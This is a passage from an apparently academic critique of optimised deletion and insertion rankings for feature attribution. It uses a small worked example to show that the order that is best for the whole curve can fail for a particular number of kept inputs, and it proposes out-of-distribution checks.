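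Møller and colleagues take the second view, assuming that faithfulness as measured by the curves is desirable. Wang and Wang call their best-scoring order the "principled explanation" of deletion, but also ask about any such optimum, "is that the desired explanation?"

The second view is right if the user wants to know what the test measures. If an engineer wants to know which patches to black out to lower a network's output fastest, the order that scores best on that test is the answer, however odd it looks. But the best order depends on the replacement value, even for linear models, as Picard and colleagues showed.

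The best order for the whole curve can also be wrong for a particular number of inputs, k. Suppose f = 3(a and b) + c, and all three inputs equal 1. The best single input to keep is c, which gives 1, but the best pair is a and b, which gives 3. No order can start with both, because the best pair leaves out c. Starting with a and b gives outputs of 0, 3 and 4, and starting with c gives 1, 1 and 4, so the insertion area is larger when a and b come first. A user who keeps only the top input from that order gets an output of 0. Møller and colleagues prove that their objective finds the best set of every size, but their proof excludes models like this one. They argue that the method is still reasonable for such models.

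Claims that an optimised ranking shows what a model uses on ordinary inputs need evidence from tests that the optimisation didn't target. Møller and colleagues' noise-trained version provides a little of this evidence, because it did well with replacement values that weren't used in its training. A stronger test would be to train Ra-NEM to support wrong labels and compare its scores with those for the predicted labels, or to apply it to a network with hand-set weights, where the correct ranking is known.
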